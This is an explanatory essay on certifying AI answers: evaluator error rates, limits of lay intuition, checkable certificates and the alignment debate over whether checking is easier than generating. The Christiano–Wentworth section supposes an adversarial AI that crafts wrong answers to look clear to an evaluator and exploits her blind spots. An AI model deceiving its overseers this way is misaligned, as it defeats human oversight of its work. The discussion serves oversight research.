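# When non-experts can judge AI answers, and when expert or formal checking is needed

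## What it means to certify an answer

To certify an answer is to accept it as correct on grounds strong enough for other people to act on it. An engineer certifies a load calculation before builders pour the concrete, and a pathologist certifies a diagnosis before a surgeon operates. In both cases, the person certifying the answer could usually have worked it out alone. Large language models, which are artificial intelligence (AI) programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, now answer questions in medicine, law, engineering and pure mathematics. Their wrong answers can read as fluently as their right ones, and the person who must decide whether to rely on an answer often could not have produced it.

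A traveller asks how to reach a town before ten in the morning, and an AI system replies that the 8:14 train connects with one at 9:02. A patient uploads a scan of his chest, and the system replies that the small shadow in the left lung is harmless. A mathematician asks about a conjecture that has been open for decades and gets back a 200-page proof. All three answers may be right, but they differ greatly in who could check them.

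### Truth, belief and grounds

Whether an answer is true does not depend on anyone's opinion of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of a coin that someone flips but never looks at, which may still have landed heads. Likewise, the shadow in the patient's lung is harmless or dangerous before any doctor examines it.

Belief is a fact about the evaluator, the person or procedure that decides whether to accept the answer. A belief can be firm, and even true, without any good reason behind it. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a man called William is sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails, and it does. He made a lucky guess, but he did not know. Similarly, a patient who trusts the system's reading because it sounds calm and thorough does not know that the shadow is harmless, even if it turns out to be.

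William lacks what philosophers call justification, though they disagree about what it consists in. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. This account is useful for certifying answers because we can measure a process by giving an evaluator many answers whose correctness is already known and counting how many she judges correctly. But a good record may not carry over to new surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Henry, who drives through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the one real barn. His eyesight is fine, but his belief that he sees a barn is true only by luck. An editor who has spent twenty years catching human writers' mistakes may likewise become unreliable when she starts on machine-written text, because it lacks the signs of carelessness she looks for.

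People are partly aware of this gap in themselves. In a small pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), more participants thought an AI answer was correct than thought they could prove it. The difference ranged from 9.1 to 16.8 percentage points and was widest on a multi-step probability problem. These are self-reports, so participants may have overestimated their abilities.

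A recent proof in mathematics shows the difference between believing an answer and certifying it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He had worked it out with Claude, the company's AI model, and it consisted of 17 million lines of code in the language Lean. James Maynard of the University of Oxford had a well-informed belief that the proof was correct, and put his certainty at 98 or 99 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics) wrote "We hereby certify" in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their reasons included that dozens of people had compiled the code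 and obtained the same result, and that several independent programs had checked the proof. A sceptic with enough computing power can repeat those steps, but nobody can repeat the judgment behind Maynard's estimate.

Alpöge had conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts of the argument that Claude supplied, so the communities certified a proof that its own author could not fully explain. Some would not call this certification. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that high-stakes fields need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use, even if an AI system could check its own output perfectly. For the Riemann proof, named groups accept the responsibility, but the understanding is still to come. That seems enough for a mathematician who wants to build on the theorem. It would be less acceptable in a hospital, where a doctor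 may have to notice that a correct general rule does not fit a particular patient.

Publishing an answer is different from certifying it. Later that November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, released a batch of AI-produced proofs in theoretical physics that the AI company OpenAI had sent them for review. They marked every item "unassessed" and said the release was not an endorsement.

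### Experts, non-experts and hard questions

A non-expert is an evaluator who lacks the training needed to answer the question unaided, and an expert is one who has it. Both terms depend on the question, so a radiologist who can read a patient's scan is a non-expert when judging a 200-page proof in number theory.

Likewise, a question is "hard" if the evaluator could not answer it reliably alone, even with time and a search engine. The traveller may have no idea when the trains run, but his question is not hard, since ten minutes with a timetable would settle it. Whether the shadow is harmless is a hard question for the patient but may be a routine one for the radiologist. Researchers who build tests for AI models often want a single scale of difficulty instead. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, rank questions by how likely a competent expert is to answer correctly at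 the first attempt. That is sensible for comparing models, but it would rank the question about the scan as easy, even though it is hard for the patient, who has to decide about surgery.

Experts can also disagree. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of the quality of AI news reporting, found fairly low agreement among experts on whether particular claims were factual. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and reasonable people can differ over how much evidence "most" requires. A top tier of experts settled the disputed labels, but their verdicts are still human judgements.

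An expert can certify an answer more easily when the question is narrower. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes study materials that an AI model writes from a university course's own documents and that a named expert checks before students see them. The expert has to compare the text with known sources rather than judge whether each sentence is true in general.

### Checks that follow rules

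A formal check follows fixed rules, so its result does not depend on the checker's insight. For example, a schoolchild and an accountant who add up the same restaurant bill should get the same total, and if they don't, at least one of them has made a mistake.

A test suite is more elaborate. A programmer lists inputs and the output each should give, and a computer runs the new program on all of them. Nobody needs to understand the program to see whether it passed. But the suite covers only those inputs, so a program that sorts names may pass five hundred tests and then crash on an empty list. Proof assistants such as Lean are at the far end of the range. They check every step of a mathematical proof, including proofs about infinitely many cases.

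Testing a mathematical claim on many cases does not necessarily prove it. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of a particular function, an infinite family of numbers, lie on a single line. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had used computers to confirm this for trillions of zeros by 2021. Their check followed fixed rules and found no exception, but it left the question open because a single zero off the line beyond the range they checked would make the hypothesis false.

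Claims about the physical world can be tested but never proved in the mathematician's sense. Doctors can test a drug on more and more people to see whether it lowers blood pressure, but the claim also covers patients nobody has treated yet. Good results make the claim more credible, and a bad result can count heavily against it.

Rules can still settle parts of an empirical answer. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, separates checking an answer against documents from checking it against measurements. An answer can pass the first check and fail the second. In the first, an evaluator looks up whether a cited paper exists and supports the claim. In the second, the evaluator compares the AI system's reading of a laboratory result with a verified measurement or a hand calculation.

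A formal check also cannot start until a person has decided what the question means, because a claim may be true on one reading and false on another. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research results, gives some very small examples: whether "natural numbers" include zero, or whether a printed decimal is exact or rounded.

### Accepting what is wrong and rejecting what is right

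An evaluator can err by approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. OpenAI approved a wrong answer among its entries for First Proof, a set of ten research-level math problems. After expert feedback, the company thought at least five of its proofs were likely correct, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that another proof it had been confident in was wrong.

Wrongful rejections attract less notice because people seldom recheck an answer they have discarded. In *NewsBench*, the AI judge was better at confirming supported claims than at identifying false ones, and it marked as unsupported a number of claims that experts had accepted. Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 of these disagreements. In 60 percent of them, the AI judge had been right to object or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile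 programme were expiring, when some were still in force. Counting an evaluator's errors requires a reference verdict, which can also be mistaken.

Two numbers describe an evaluator's record. The true acceptance rate, *s*, is the share of correct answers that the evaluator approves. The false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves. For example, an evaluator who approves 90 of 100 correct answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones has an *s* of 0.9 and an *f* of 0.3.

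Neither *s* nor *f* means much alone. An evaluator who approves everything has a perfect *s* of 1, but *f* is also 1, so the approval carries no information. An evaluator who rejects everything never approves a wrong answer but is equally useless. An approval is evidence that an answer is correct only to the extent that *s* exceeds *f*, and how confident it should make us also depends on what share of the answers were correct to begin with.

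### Who could check the train, the scan and the proof

The traveller can check the train connection himself. He finds both trains in the operator's timetable and sees whether the gap leaves time to change platforms. This is close to a formal check, and someone unfamiliar with the railway would reach the same verdict. But it only compares the answer with a document, and he needs the departure board to find out whether the 8:14 is running that morning. A mistake would make him late if he approved a wrong answer, or lead him to take an earlier train if he rejected a correct one.

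The patient cannot check the AI system's reading of his lung scan. He can judge whether the explanation is clear, but that tells him little about whether it is correct. A radiologist can check the reading, preferably by looking at the images before she sees the system's verdict and comparing them with any older scans. She can also order another scan after some months to see whether the shadow has grown, or have a colleague take a tissue sample. These are empirical tests and can be wrong, for example if the needle misses the diseased spot. Formal rules can check only small parts of the question, such as whether the file belongs to this patient. Approving a wrong verdict of "harmless" may leave a cancer untreated, while rejecting a correct one may lead to a needless operation.

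For the 200-page proof the pool of readers shrinks again. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) observes that the details of very long arguments may be accessible to only a few experts in the world. The alternative is to rewrite the proof in a language such as Lean and let a computer go through it, and until recently the rewriting cost too much for most research. A real proof of about this size gives a sense of the change. In September 2026 OpenAI, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published an AI-produced proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated what it would have taken people to formalise its 166 pages. He started from a rule of thumb of 2005, forty hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook, and supposed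 that research is 20 times as demanding:

166 pages × 40 hours × 20 = 132,800 hours

OpenAI reports that its AI model did the formalising and verification in 17 hours. Even without the factor of 20, which is a guess, the total would be 6,640 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person.

A non-expert with the Lean version and the right software can rerun the check of every step, but this does not tell her everything an expert would want to know. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, point out that "the proof has been verified" combines several questions. A machine can determine whether each step follows from the ones before. An expert must judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians had been asking, and the mathematical community must work out over time whether the result matters.

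A traveller with a timetable, a radiologist and a proof assistant can all approve an answer, but their approvals do not give the same certainty. When is a non-expert's ordinary judgement enough? How much certainty does an approval give, depending on who or what gave it? And what can people still certify when they supervise AI systems that know more than they do, on work that can't be checked against a reference or by formal proof?

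## Where common-sense judgement is reliable

Common-sense judgement is judgement based on ordinary experience, without special training or a written method. A cook uses it when she assumes that three tablespoons of salt in a cake recipe is a misprint. She hasn't studied food chemistry and doesn't look anything up. The traveller with the timetable wasn't using common-sense judgement, because comparing an answer with a printed table is a method, even if a very short one.

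### A regular environment and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose quick decisions were often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) reported that they had expected to disagree about when to trust intuition but mostly didn't. They treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back what the person has stored in memory. For this to work, the same cues must reliably go with the same outcomes, and the person must have a chance to learn them through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

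Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not say how. People who pick shares do not meet the regularity condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already be reflected in the price. Long-range political forecasters do not meet it either. In Philip Tetlock's research, which Kahneman and Klein cite, highly educated experts were no better at these forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

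The same conditions can separate the AI claims that ordinary users can judge from those they can't. If an AI system says that milk left on the kitchen table in August will be sour by the next day, common sense is enough to judge the claim, because milk behaves much the same every summer and anyone who has left a carton out saw the result the next morning. If it says that two medicines are safe to take together, a patient can't judge the claim from experience. The body may be regular enough for pharmacologists to study the combination, but the patient has perhaps never taken it before, and slow damage to his liver might not show for months. More experience might not help him judge a claim that a certain share will rise next year, because he could watch share prices daily for decades and still not learn to predict them.

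It helps to know which condition has failed. The patient has good reason to ask a pharmacist, who may have the evidence he lacks about the medicines, but it's doubtful that anyone has the missing evidence about the share.

Feeling certain is a poor substitute for checking the conditions. Kahneman and Klein argue that correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same to the person who has them, and that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, whatever its quality. One of their examples is a puzzle that Shane Frederick studied. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone thinks at once that the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. About half the students at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Harvard, and about 90 percent at somewhat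 less selective ones, gave the wrong answer without making this check, which takes a few seconds.

### The Monty Hall problem

A more famous puzzle is the Monty Hall problem, named after an American game show host. A contestant picks one of three closed doors, knowing that one hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other two doors to show a goat, choosing at random if both hide goats. He then offers to let her switch to the remaining closed door. Should she switch?

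Most people say that it makes no difference. Two doors are left and the car is behind one of them, so the chances must be even. But there are only three places where the car can be, all equally likely, and it is easy to go through them. Suppose she picked door 1:

| Car is behind | Host opens | If she stays | If she switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or 3 | Wins | Loses |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | Loses | Wins |
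| Door 3 | Door 2 | Loses | Wins |

In the Monty Hall problem, switching doors wins the car with probability 2/3. People who answer intuitively overlook the host's knowledge of where the car is. When the contestant's first choice is wrong, which happens two times in three, the host can open only one of the other two doors, and the car is behind the one he leaves shut.

If the host opened one of the other doors without knowing what was behind it and happened to reveal a goat, the contestant's first door and the remaining one would each have a probability of 1/2. The contestant sees the same thing whether or not the host knows, which may be why intuition does so badly here.

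Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine *Parade*, gave the correct answer in September 1990. She estimated that about 10,000 readers wrote to her, nearly 1,000 of them with doctorates. Most told her she was wrong, and some wrote from university mathematics departments. Her column had not spelled out the host's rule, but she later said that very few of the readers raised this and nearly all simply insisted that two doors meant even chances.

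Vos Savant asked school classes to play the Monty Hall game and count their wins. If a class switches in 300 rounds, it should win about 200 if she is right and about 150 if her critics are, and chance will almost never produce a gap that large. Classes across the country tried it and found that she was right. The mathematician Paul Erdős also refused to believe the answer until his friend Andrew Vázsonyi showed him a computer simulation. He then accepted it, but was annoyed that he still couldn't see why it was true.

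The game is regular, so it meets Kahneman and Klein's first condition, but people lack practice with clear feedback. A contestant plays once and has a one in three chance of losing even if she switches. A loss would look to her like proof that she should have stayed. The simulation provides hundreds of rounds in a few minutes. It also follows fixed rules, so a doubtful reader can run it herself without having to trust vos Savant or anyone with a doctorate.

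The letter writers with doctorates were educated and sure of themselves, and some had the training the problem calls for. They went wrong because they answered from intuition instead of listing three cases. An early study by Amos Tversky and Kahneman found something similar among statisticians and experts in research methods, two of whom had written statistics textbooks. When they picked sample sizes by intuition, they chose poorly and failed to apply rules they knew. So a confident answer from an educated person does not show that the two conditions hold for the question at hand.

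### Why people misjudge their own reach

People would be safer if they could tell when their common sense is unreliable. Psychologists have found at least two reasons why they often can't.

The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts their experiment. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. After they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, their ratings fell. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking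 pasta. The effect has held up, at least for devices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three preregistered studies with a total of 607 participants.

Part of the explanation may be that people mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not to learn about radio waves. Someone who has heated a house for twenty years may similarly feel able to judge an AI system's advice on whether a new boiler will suit it, because he knows how to use the thermostat. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* makes the plausible prediction that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get, because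 people may count what they can look up as something they know.

Readers can test their understanding of an explanation with a simple method based on Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Before relying on the explanation, a reader can put it away and try to write it out step by step. If she can't, she has found a limit in her own understanding. Even if she can, the explanation may still be false. Discovering such limits can also change how people treat advice. In five studies, reported in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020) found that people who had just been made aware of their ignorance gave more weight to economists' opinions.

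The other reason is the easiness effect, which makes lay readers more willing to judge a scientific claim on their own when the text is easy to read. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave non-experts short arguments for medical claims. One version was full of technical terms and the other used familiar words instead, but the medical question was equally complicated in both. Readers of the easy version agreed more with the claim, trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to ask an expert.

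Lisa Scharrer's group later repeated this with real journalism. Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, describes how 73 German adults read about a friend who wanted to know, for instance, whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each participant read two published articles written for experts and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. Participants again agreed more with the popular articles and were less inclined to consult an expert after reading them. Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* raises what seems a fair doubt about whether readers would be as confident about photosynthesis or the movement of continents as about coffee and strokes.

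*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) measured the effect in 43 students who firmly believed that humans are causing climate change. Each read four texts about its causes. On a seven-point scale, their trust in their own judgement averaged 3.95 after easy texts and 3.28 after difficult ones. Their wish to leave the question to an expert averaged 4.28 after easy texts and 4.63 after difficult ones. The shifts were modest and the sample was small. Even after easy texts, the students' trust in their own judgement only reached about the middle of the scale.

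Warnings have helped only partly. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), 179 students watched short animated summaries of psychology studies, some in plain language and some in the wording of the scientific abstracts. The plain versions seemed more credible and made viewers more confident that they could evaluate the study. Some participants had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute film explaining this easiness effect, but it made no difference. However, the article also mentions experiments in which readers found texts more credible when they included references and details of method, so a scholarly style can impress people too.

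These experiments measured readers' agreement and confidence, not how often they were right. But simpler wording gives a reader no new way to check a medical claim, so it should not make her less inclined to ask a doctor. The finding matters for AI because a chatbot will restate any answer in simpler words as often as the user likes. Each version may feel easier to judge than the last, even though the user still lacks the evidence needed to judge it.

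### Good writing as a signal

Readers have long used the surface of a text as a reasonable clue to its quality. A supposed bank letter with the bank's name misspelled is probably a fraud. The clue was even better in technical subjects, because writing like an expert required knowledge of the subject. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Live Science for *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and "emphasize the wrong things", but that "AI has broken that signal".

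The rates *s* and *f* make his point exact. Suppose 80 of every 100 correct proofs are well written, but only 20 of every 100 wrong ones are. A reader who approves every well-written proof has an *s* of 0.8 and an *f* of 0.2, which is respectable without checking any steps. If software then polishes every proof, she approves them all, and both rates rise to 1. The regularity she relied on is gone, and she may be slow to notice because she gets no prompt feedback when she accepts a wrong proof.

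Tao's remark is an expert's observation, not a measurement, and later experiments on AI answers are relevant to how far it holds for other readers. It fits what Kahneman and Klein say about confidence, since AI text is usually coherent whether or not it is true. Training models on human approval may strengthen this effect. An answer that breaks off or garbles its terms is still suspect, but fluency is no longer much reason to trust one.

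### What common sense still catches

Non-experts still have reason to judge AI answers on technical subjects. Kahneman and Klein agree that most intuitive judgements are sound, and an answer to a hard question may contain parts that are easy to judge.

Non-experts can use common sense to catch wrong magnitudes, contradictions and absurd conclusions in AI answers. If an AI system recommends a single dose of 5 grams of paracetamol, a parent with a box of 500-milligram tablets can work out that this means ten tablets and realise that the dose is too high, without knowing any pharmacology. If a summary of a lease gives the term as three years from March 2025 but the end date as March 2027, a careful reader can see the contradiction, though she may need the lease itself to find out which statement is wrong. She also needs no legal training to reject a summary which concludes that the landlord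 owes the tenant rent.

The 2021 study of climate texts gives some experimental support for this. Easy wording raised the students' agreement only when the text fitted what they already believed. Because of their prior beliefs, it did not make them more likely to agree with a text that wrongly blamed the sun or the earth's orbit for climate change.

But false beliefs would presumably lead people to reject a fluent, true answer in the same way. Thousands of *Parade* readers thought vos Savant's correct answer was absurd. A surprising conclusion is therefore a reason to check an answer further, but only sometimes a reason to reject it. A contradiction is stronger evidence of an error, because two incompatible dates can't both be right, whatever the reader believes about leases.

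All these checks work by finding signs of error, but many wrong answers contain no visible ones. The AI system's statement that the shadow in the patient's lung is harmless contains no odd number or contradiction, and it would read the same if the shadow were a tumour.

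## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

A reader can confirm some answers herself, rather than just look for signs of error, even if she could never have found them. Suppose she asks an AI system whether 8051 is prime, meaning that only 1 and itself divide it exactly. The system replies that it isn't, because 8051 is 83 times 97. She multiplies 83 by 97 and gets 8051, so she knows the answer is right. She doesn't need to know how the system found the factors or how often it is wrong about other numbers.

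The economist Gary Smith has written that people who know an answer don't need to ask a language model and people who don't know it can't trust one. *Generate but verify*, a post on a statistics blog, quotes a reply from Bob Carpenter, who works on statistical software. Carpenter can never remember the exact commands for plotting, so he asks chatbots for the code, which he can verify once he sees it. He is right to reject Smith's rule as a general one, because someone who doesn't know the factors of 8051 can still check a proposed pair by multiplying them. However, Carpenter says that in some sense he already knows the tools, and a commenter under the post finds it harder to spot a subtle bug than to write the code.

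### One multiplication or 24 divisions

Without the AI system, the reader could look for a factor of 8051 by trial division, dividing by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn. She would need 23 divisions to reach 83, the 23rd prime, but only one multiplication to check it. The gap widens enormously as the number grows. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. A computer can confirm the right pair in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this difficulty.

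Now suppose she asks about 8053, and the system correctly replies that it is prime. There is no pair of factors to multiply, so to check the answer by trial division, she would have to divide 8053 by each of the 24 primes up to 89 and find a remainder every time. She can stop at 89 because the square root of 8053 is just under 90, and any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. One pair of factors would be enough to show that a number isn't prime, but to confirm that it is prime this way, she has to rule out every candidate.

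### A certificate for experts

In 1975 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate after all. For 8053, the certificate consists of the number 2 and the prime factors of 8052, which are 2, 3, 11 and 61. To check it, a reader raises 2 to five different powers, divides each result by 8053 and notes the remainder:

| Power of 2 | Source of the exponent | Remainder after division by 8053 |
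|---|---|---|
| 2^8052 | 8053 − 1 | 1 |
| 2^4026 | 8052 ÷ 2 | 8052 |
| 2^2684 | 8052 ÷ 3 | 3497 |
| 2^732 | 8052 ÷ 11 | 2180 |
| 2^132 | 8052 ÷ 61 | 6694 |

The certificate is valid if the first remainder is 1 and none of the others is.

This works because the remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when divided by 8053, eventually reach 1 and then repeat in a cycle. The first row shows that the length of the cycle divides 8052, and the other four rows rule out every shorter length. The powers of 2 therefore leave 8052 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 8052. Suppose one of these numbers, *d*, were a factor of 8053 other than 1. Some power of 2 would leave the remainder *d*, and because *d* divides 8053, it would also divide that power. Every factor of a power of 2 is even, except 1, so *d* would be even. But 8053 is odd and has no even factors, so no such *d* exists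 and 8053 is prime.

For a number as small as 8053, this takes more work than 24 divisions. For a prime of 100 digits, trial division would take more than 10^47 divisions, while a computer could check a Pratt certificate in under a second. (Large primes within the certificate need certificates of their own, and so on down to small ones.)

A reader who has never studied number theory can compute the five remainders with free software and see that they match the table. But this gives her no reason to think that 8053 is prime unless she follows the argument above or trusts the mathematicians who have. By contrast, she learned at school why 83 × 97 = 8051 shows that 8051 is not prime. So the ease of checking an answer, like the difficulty of a question, depends on the evaluator. She only has to accept Pratt's theorem once, though, and can then check the certificate of any other prime without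 asking an expert.

### NP and the shortest round trip

In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, and no certificate passes the check if the answer is "no". "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. If the power is the square, a question twice as long takes about four times the work. The work of searching through every combination grows much faster, because a single extra item can double it.

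Whether 8051 has a factor between 1 and 100 is a question in NP, and 83 is a certificate for "yes". Carpenter describes an NP method as guessing and then checking. NP includes all of P, the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains questions outside P, whose answers are quick to check but slow to find, but this has not been proved.

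The definition of NP does not require "no" answers to be easy to check. Suppose a delivery driver has to visit 19 towns and return to her depot, and an AI system tells her she can do it in under 500 km. It can list the towns in order, and anyone with a road atlas can add up the 20 distances. If the system also claims that no shorter round trip exists, the list is not enough to check that claim. There are about 60 million billion possible round trips, so a computer that tried a billion a second would need nearly two years to try them all. Better algorithms can solve the problem for 20 towns in seconds, but no known kind of certificate for this claim stays short on every map as the number of towns grows.

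Some claims that nothing better exists do have short certificates. Suppose the driver only wants the shortest route from one town to another, and the system says it is 480 km. The system can write a number beside every town on the map, with 0 at the start and 480 at the destination, so that the numbers of any two towns joined by a road differ by no more than the road's length in kilometres. Any route from 0 to 480 must then be at least 480 km long, because no road can raise the number by more than its length. If the system also gives a route of exactly 480 km, the driver can be sure it is the shortest. Checking every road is tedious but takes only subtraction. Cook mentions similar certificates for a large family of optimisation problems, where a powerful computer may find the best solution and a phone can check it.

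### The case against a general rule

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who has led AI safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes a principle for supervising AI systems, which is that checking is generally easier than finding. For example, people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if another AI system points to a possible bug, they can tell much more easily whether it is one.

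John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), has argued against the general principle that checking an answer is easier than finding it. He says many people who believe it are thinking of tasks such as solving equations or guessing passwords. These tasks are in NP, and a problem only belongs to NP if its solutions are easy to check. So if NP is larger than P, the class of problems that are easy to solve, this shows only that finding can be harder than checking among problems whose solutions are easy to check.

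Wentworth argues that for some problems, checking an answer is harder than finding one. His example is writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can write one that prints "hello" and ends. But a checker needs a method that works on any program she might receive, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. For instance, a program might search for a contradiction in the usual axioms of arithmetic and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians expect it to run forever, but they could never confirm this by watching it run.

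The comparison seems a little unfair, since the writer can choose an easy program while the checker has to be ready for any program. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who also works on AI alignment, made a related objection. If both sides face the same question and any valid kind of certificate is allowed, checking can't be harder than finding, because the checker can ignore the certificate and use the finder's method.

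That is correct, but a person who delegates work to an AI system is often in the position Wentworth describes, because the system chooses the answer she has to judge. Anyone can multiply two large primes and say that the product has exactly two prime factors. To check this from the product alone, she would have to factor it. If she also receives the two primes, she only needs to multiply them and test that each is prime. The same true statement can therefore be nearly impossible or quite easy to check, depending on what comes with it, so it makes sense to ask for the certificate (here, the two primes) along with the answer.

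Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, later took the argument beyond mathematics, saying that most real-world problems are outside NP. His example is choosing the refrigerator that best serves his own long-term values. Even if an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. One commenter replied that choosing a refrigerator isn't the kind of formal problem that complexity theory classifies, which is a fair correction but doesn't make the choice easier to check.

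Another commenter pointed out that "easier than generation" does not mean "easy". Buyers may miss a refrigerator's flaws, but buying one still makes sense unless they could more easily build a better one. But when someone has to certify an answer, it doesn't help much that producing it would have been even harder. Checking a 200-page proof may take far less work than discovering it and still be too difficult for almost everyone.

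### Sending back unclear answers

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, defended the principle by appealing to ordinary work instead of complexity theory. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. He compared the halting example to asking someone for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is barely over six inches, the customer might need precise instruments and a definition of "tall" to check it, but she can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and gets a baffling one can reject it.

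An evaluator who follows this rule rejects many correct answers, so her true acceptance rate *s* is low, but she keeps the false acceptance rate *f* low too. This is often worthwhile, as long as a clear answer exists and the AI system can produce it. The rule would not help the patient with the shadow in his lung, because no rewording of the reply would let him tell whether the shadow is harmless.

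Wentworth answered that an adversary will look for a wrong answer that seems clear to the evaluator, so she will have no reason to send it back.

Asking again also has a cost even if nobody is trying to fool her. Suppose she approves 5 percent of wrong answers and the AI system can't solve the problem, so everything it sends is wrong. If she keeps rejecting answers and asking for new ones, up to 20 in all, and her mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that she ends up approving a wrong answer is:

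1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

An adversary who knows her blind spots may need only one attempt.

Christiano expected that someone else, possibly another AI system, could show the evaluator what she had missed. After looking at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide harmful behaviour in innocent-looking code, he thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. If the evaluator couldn't follow the explanation of a security flaw, the person who found it could prove it was real by breaking into the system. Debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, builds on the same hope. In theory, it could handle problems in a class called PSPACE, which probably extends well beyond NP.

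Wentworth was not persuaded. He thought the lack of known examples was weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice cases where this doesn't work. He also took the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people can't always follow a correct objection, though another participant replied that juries may go wrong for other reasons. Also, an evaluator who confirms and fixes every bug she is shown still doesn't know whether any are left.

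This matters more when a missed error would do more harm. Wentworth remarked that if overlooking a mistake in a paper carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review one. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write one either, and that delegation only needs a meaningful chance of catching fraud. Christiano's view seems stronger for everyday work, where people can find and fix many errors later. But if a single hidden flaw would be disastrous, a good chance of catching it is not enough.

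### What a non-expert can check

A non-expert can check an answer most easily when it comes with a short certificate that she understands. Length matters even when every step is simple. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them. Sometimes someone else can do the difficult part of checking in advance. For example, an answer key lets anybody mark a competition problem, and a good test suite lets anybody check a program in much the same way.

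A claim about one case is also easier to check. If the claim is "Line 212 of this program sends the user's password to a stranger," the reader knows where to look and may be able to watch it happen. "This program never reveals a password" is harder to check because it covers every line and every possible input. A non-expert might therefore ask an AI system to look for specific faults in a contract or a program, and be more cautious about trusting it if it says there are none.

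A non-expert can judge some answers by observing the outcome. Wei says that a layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, even though a team of engineers took years to write it. A user can see whether photos appear when she posts them, but not whether the site stores her password safely. The outcome may also come too late to be useful. It would take years to find out whether a diet of only bison and broccoli is good for people. A chair can feel fine in the shop, but a sore neck may appear only after long use and with no obvious cause, as Wentworth notes of his own desk.

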